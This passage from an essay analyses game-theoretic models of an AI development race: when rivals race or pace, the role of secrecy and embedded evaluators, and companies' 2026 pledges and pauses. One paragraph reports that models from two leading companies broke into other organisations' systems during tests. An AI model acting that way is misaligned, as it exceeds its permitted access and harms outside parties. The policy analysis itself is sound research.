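| 4 times as large | 20% |
| 19 times as large | 5% |

Below these levels the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above them it is a coordination game, because a developer whose rival is racing still gains by racing. Doing so gives it an even chance of winning and does not change the risk of catastrophe.

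The loss from coming second doesn't affect the threshold, because a developer can't lose to a rival that has stopped. Fear of losing is therefore a reason to race only while the rival is racing. An American official who fears a Chinese victory should care a great deal about whether China would stop, but that fear alone doesn't make the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

Two developers can also disagree about which game they are in. If both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, but one thinks catastrophe would be 4 times as bad as winning would be good and the other thinks 19 times, only the second would keep its promise to slow down.

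The calculation assumes that a second AI project adds no danger of its own. If each system built instead has a separate chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, joining a race adds to the risk and is worthwhile only if *p* is below 1 / *C*. When catastrophe is 4 times as large as the gain, developers would stop together at risks between 20 and 25 per cent, and above 25 per cent each would stop whatever its rival did.

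Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for one state being ahead of the other. Each chooses between pausing and racing, and they assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Four outcomes are possible, depending on the cost of catastrophe, the size of the lead and how much the winner gains over the loser:

- Both pause, because catastrophe would be so costly that neither wants to race.
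- Both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both pause if they trust each other, and race if they don't.
- The leader pauses, but the follower sees a chance to overtake and races.

The last possibility is missing from the two-by-two tables above, where the competitors are identical. It means a leader's restraint can fail even if the leader would have been happy to share the result. Roussel and colleagues also find that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause possible even when a catastrophe would be less severe, and that moderate uncertainty about who would win helps too.

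The paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous, and it cites expert statements and opinion polls. In one 2023 poll, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. This is fairly weak evidence about what governments would do, since the model depends on how leaders weigh catastrophe against defeat. Dung is one of the paper's authors, so it is not an independent check on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Two other authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

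### A model in which ruin deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model, two players are close to deploying AGI. It is safe with probability π and, if safe, is worth *V*, of which the loser gets a share *S*. Deploying it costs *I*. Unsafe AGI costs each player *D*, whichever of them deployed it. The expected payoffs are:

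- Deploying first: (1 − *S*) × π × *V* − (1 − π) × *D* − *I*
- Coming second: *S* × π × *V* − (1 − π) × *D*

A player deploys as soon as going first is better than coming second. The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π) × *D*, is the same in either case, so it gives neither player a reason to wait, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

For example, suppose AGI is worth 100, has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and costs 10 to deploy, and the loser gets nothing.

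| Cost of ruin to each player | Deploying first | Coming second | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 500 | −30 | −100 | 70 |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |

Tan calls cases like the last two rows the "suicide region", where a player expects to lose by deploying but would lose more by coming second. The region grows with the loss from ruin. In this example a player deploys once AGI is worth 12.5, but to justify the risk, AGI would have to be worth 137.5 if ruin means a loss of 500, and 262.5 if it means a loss of 1,000.

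But the comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. If that outcome is worth 0, and two players that race are equally likely to come first, the middle row of the table becomes this game:

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | −100 |
| Race | −30 | −65 |

This is a coordination game, with the same pattern as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final table. Every case in the suicide region is also a coordination game, because deploying first there is by definition worse than nobody deploying but better than coming second. Tan's finding that greater danger widens the suicide region therefore describes the same cases as other writers' finding that greater danger makes a joint stop possible. They disagree about whether the players can still reach the top left corner of the table, where nobody deploys.

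Tan thinks competing developers can't slow down. In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, cooperation becomes stable once the harm from unsafe AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model covers the period before a race begins, whereas developers already in a race take their rival's acceleration for granted. That assumption is reasonable for the last days before a launch, but much less convincing for the years of development beforehand, when a developer can still react to its rival.

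Tan also compares going first with coming second on the same date, although in the model AGI becomes safer the longer researchers work on it. If they learned at a rate of 0.5 a year, the chance of safe AGI would be 39 per cent after one year and 78 per cent after three. Both players would therefore benefit if both waited, but the model leaves this benefit out of the decision to deploy.

#### The careful developer's reason to race

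In Tan's model, the cost of ruin does matter if a player believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, but it then makes the race worse. If a player thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 70 per cent, it has an additional reason to go first, worth a tenth of the cost of ruin. If the cost of ruin is 500, that is 50. Both players can believe this about each other, and several AI companies have justified their own work in roughly this way. This reason to go first disappears when the rival stops, because there is no longer a less safe project to get ahead of.

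#### Sharing the prize

Tan proposes closing the suicide region by giving the loser part of the prize or by making developers liable for unsafe deployment. In the example with a ruin cost of 500, the loser would need about 48 per cent of the prize. A 70/30 split would only raise the value at which players deploy from 12.5 to about 31. In Armstrong and colleagues' more encouraging model, giving the loser a third of the prize was enough to make the race much safer.

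One problem with liability is that nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Tan answers that smaller disasters would come from the same failures, and a developer can't know in advance how large a disaster it will cause. The threat of paying for a survivable accident could therefore discourage it from risking an accident of any size.

### How dangerous a race must be before firms will pace

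*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other throughout the race and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, a disaster can happen at any moment and end both firms' profits for good.

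Under what the paper calls pacing, a firm that is behind develops as fast as it can, while the leader stops at some point and waits. Once the firms are level and safety research has caught up, both advance at the speed of safety research. Whether this is stable depends on four numbers:

- α is how fast a firm's profit grows from its own progress at top speed.
- β is how fast its profit shrinks from its rival's progress at top speed.
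- *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed.
- *h* is the rate of disaster in a race, averaged in a way that gives more weight to the near future.

Pacing is stable if *h* is at least (1 − *g*) × (α − β). Racing is stable if *h* is at most (1 − *g*) × α.

Whether firms should slow down depends on how the danger of racing compares with what they gain from speed. If both race, each firm's profit grows faster because of its own progress and more slowly because of its rival's. If the danger is smaller than this net gain, both firms would prefer to race even if they trusted each other completely. If a rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down gives up the whole benefit of its own progress and still loses profit to its rival's, so the danger must be greater for slowing down to be worthwhile.

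For example, suppose a firm's own progress at top speed raises its profit by 8 per cent a month, its rival's lowers it by 6 per cent, and safety research moves at half speed. If the rate of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, the results are:

| Rate of disaster per month | Chance of disaster in a year of racing | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Below 11% | Racing only |
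| 1% to 4% | 11% to 38% | Racing and pacing |
| Above 4% | Above 38% | Pacing only |

In the middle row, the firms are in a coordination game. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced all along. That small loss is enough to deter it from slowing down. In Gan's model, too, one firm's restraint achieved much less than a common rule.

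The form of the prize has a less obvious effect here than in models where firms cannot respond to each other. If a rival's progress lowered profit by 7 per cent a month instead of 6, pacing would become stable at a disaster rate of 0.5 per cent instead of 1. Firms that mostly take profit from each other gain little by racing together, so they give up less by slowing down. A technology that makes both firms rich as it improves is harder to slow down. Racing would still be stable at disaster rates up to 4 per cent, however, which is a wide range of risks.

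Pacing also has to start early enough. Models that are too advanced for current safety research keep creating risk during a pause, and if safety research is far behind, firms would have to bear that risk for a long time with no growth in profit. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms prefer to race once safety research lags by more than a certain amount. An agreement that would have worked in one year could therefore be impossible a few years later, even though the danger had grown.

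Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. So does greater patience, because patient firms give more weight to dangers later in the race. But if risk increases steadily as AI gets further ahead of safety research, racing can remain stable even when safety research is almost as fast as AI development, so developers may still need an agreement to slow down.

### Models that rivals can't see

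Two firms can keep each other to a slower pace if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. The threat works only if a firm can tell that its rival has sped up, which it may not be able to do while the rival keeps its best model private.

Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and releasing it. A firm that cheats gains a lead equal to the delay multiplied by its extra speed, and that lead is permanent by the time its rival responds.

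The next table applies their formulas to the same example, with firms that discount future profits by 3 per cent a month.

| Rate of disaster per month | Longest delay at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 1.2% | 3 months |
| 1.5% | 8 months |
| 2% | 17 months |
| 3% | 40 months |
| 4% or more | Any delay |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. If firms believed the rate was 1.2 per cent, keeping models private for four months instead of three would end the arrangement. If they believed it was 3 per cent, they could tolerate much longer delays than any AI company is likely to have. The figures in months depend on invented growth rates, so they don't show how much secrecy the real industry could tolerate.

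Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from revealing their internal progress before release. One way is to let an outside organisation such as METR place evaluators inside the company. A firm that does this gives up the chance to cheat in secret, which makes its promise to slow down more believable. Fermi and Rabi used similar reasoning when they proposed a ban on hydrogen bombs in 1949, since other countries could probably have detected a test. A training run causes no explosion for outsiders to detect, so they would need access to the company.

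### Slow news and doubtful rivals

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, models firms that cannot resume development once they stop. In this model, the danger comes from developing new technology, so it ends when both firms stop. They keep the profits from what they have already built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, though it may be well beyond where a firm without a serious rival would have stopped. In one example, the latest stopping point is further along when market share depends more on the difference in capability between the two firms. It is 1.0 units of progress when each firm's share is fixed at half, 3.5 when capability affects shares moderately, and 4.7 when the effect is twice as strong. This supports the earlier finding that races become more dangerous when a small advantage counts for more.

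A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and it remains exposed to whatever the rival does in the meantime. If firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, two firms that each expect the other to keep going may never stop. They could still both stop if each expected the other to, but this isn't guaranteed. If firms find out fast enough, every race ends, but each firm would still like the other to stop first, so both go on for longer than they should.

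The firms also have to believe that the rival is willing to stop at all. Fudenberg and Koh allow for a chance that it never will, whatever it sees. In their main example, taking the unit of time as a year, a race brings disaster after one year on average. Stopping together is worth 10, racing until disaster about 1.2, and stopping beside a rival that never stops about 0.7. If news takes two years on average to arrive, their formulas give these results:

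| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Willing firms stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Stopping can pay even for the firm that goes first, and an endless race becomes less likely |

At a 50 per cent chance, the probability that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4 per cent.

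A firm needs so little trust to stop first because the race is so dangerous. It loses about 0.5 if its rival keeps racing, but gains almost 9 if its rival stops too. A moderately dangerous race may be harder to stop than an extremely dangerous one. If disaster took 20 months on average, stopping first would be worthwhile only if the firm thought there was at least about a 38 per cent chance that its rival was willing to stop. With less trust than that, both firms would race until disaster.

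When trust is low, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can prevent a joint stop. A firm that expects to find out quickly is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait for proof, neither stops. At 8 per cent trust in the main example, a joint stop is possible if news takes more than about 28 months on average, impossible between 28 and 7 months, and possible again below 7 months. This seems a poor reason to withhold news from rivals, because the problem disappears when trust is higher or news is very fast.

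Both papers model only two firms. The real race has at least five large American developers and several Chinese ones, and each would need to trust all the others. If a company thought each of four rivals had an independent 90 per cent chance of being willing to stop, it should put the chance that all four are willing at only 66 per cent.

*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that AI already in use is harmless. Fudenberg and Koh note that if the danger continued after every firm stopped development, firms would care only about how much further progress added to it. A severe but constant danger would then not slow them, because they would face it whether or not they stopped. Theft and misuse of existing models are dangers of this kind, but losing control of a much more capable future model is not.

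### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This decision makes sense in a coordination game if Anthropic expected its rivals to race, and in a prisoner's dilemma whatever it expected, so it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if the others stopped.

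Much of what followed was public support for slowing down together. A July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in favour of slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

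A company can easily say it supports a joint slowdown. One that intended to cheat would have just as much reason to say so as an honest one, and more reason to leave the details vague. The promises about evaluators are more informative. Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. If both keep their word, each could learn sooner what the other is building. But this would not help rivals if the evaluators reported only to the company they were inspecting, and neither promise limits how fast anyone develops AI.

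The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed later that month, has the same limitation. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. An auditor might find that a company has broken its own safety rules, but a company could race within those rules without breaking the accord.

#### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. These pauses may not be early examples of pacing, because a company whose AI attacks outsiders has good reasons to stop even if it has no competitors. It could face lawsuits, lose customers and invite regulation, and it needs time to find out what went wrong.

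The summer pauses were responses to the companies' own failures and did not depend on what anyone else did. In a reciprocal slowdown, a company would instead slow down a project that was working as intended, tell its competitors, and stay at the slower pace only as long as they slowed down too.

In the bleakest model, Tan predicts that smaller disasters will not deter companies from accelerating, because the prize for coming first remains. Two leading companies accepted delays after incidents that fell far short of a disaster, which is some evidence against the model. But the delays lasted only weeks, and the model is about the final decision to deploy AGI, when a few weeks might decide who wins. A company that accepts a short delay in an ordinary year may not accept one then.

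### Who gains from a joint slowdown

Critics of pacing, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The objection is serious because an agreement to slow down resembles a cartel. Competitors that agree to improve their products more slowly can spend less on research and worry less about losing customers.

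Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model shows why the two motives are hard to separate. Its firms care only about profit. They pace because a disaster would end that profit, and they do so exactly when pacing earns them more than racing. Customers, who would have to wait longer for better AI, have no say. The firms also ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, so they may agree to slow down less often than would be best for society, even though an agreement would make them richer.

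Whether a slowdown protects incumbents depends on what it restricts. In Fudenberg and Koh's version, the leader waits while the follower develops at full speed, so the leader gives up its advantage. A limit on only the most capable models would work similarly, since a newcomer could catch up before the limit affected it. Requiring a licence or an expensive audit of every developer would protect incumbents, because a company with billions in revenue could pay for it far more easily than a new one.

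Even a limit at the frontier would give the leaders some protection. A newcomer with a better method could match them but not overtake them, and overtaking is how Anthropic and other latecomers won much of their business. The companies with the most customers, data centres and cash would then compete on those strengths. A government that wanted to slow development without creating a cartel could tie the limit to published safety tests and raise it as safety research improved, so that the leading companies could not decide among themselves how long it lasted.
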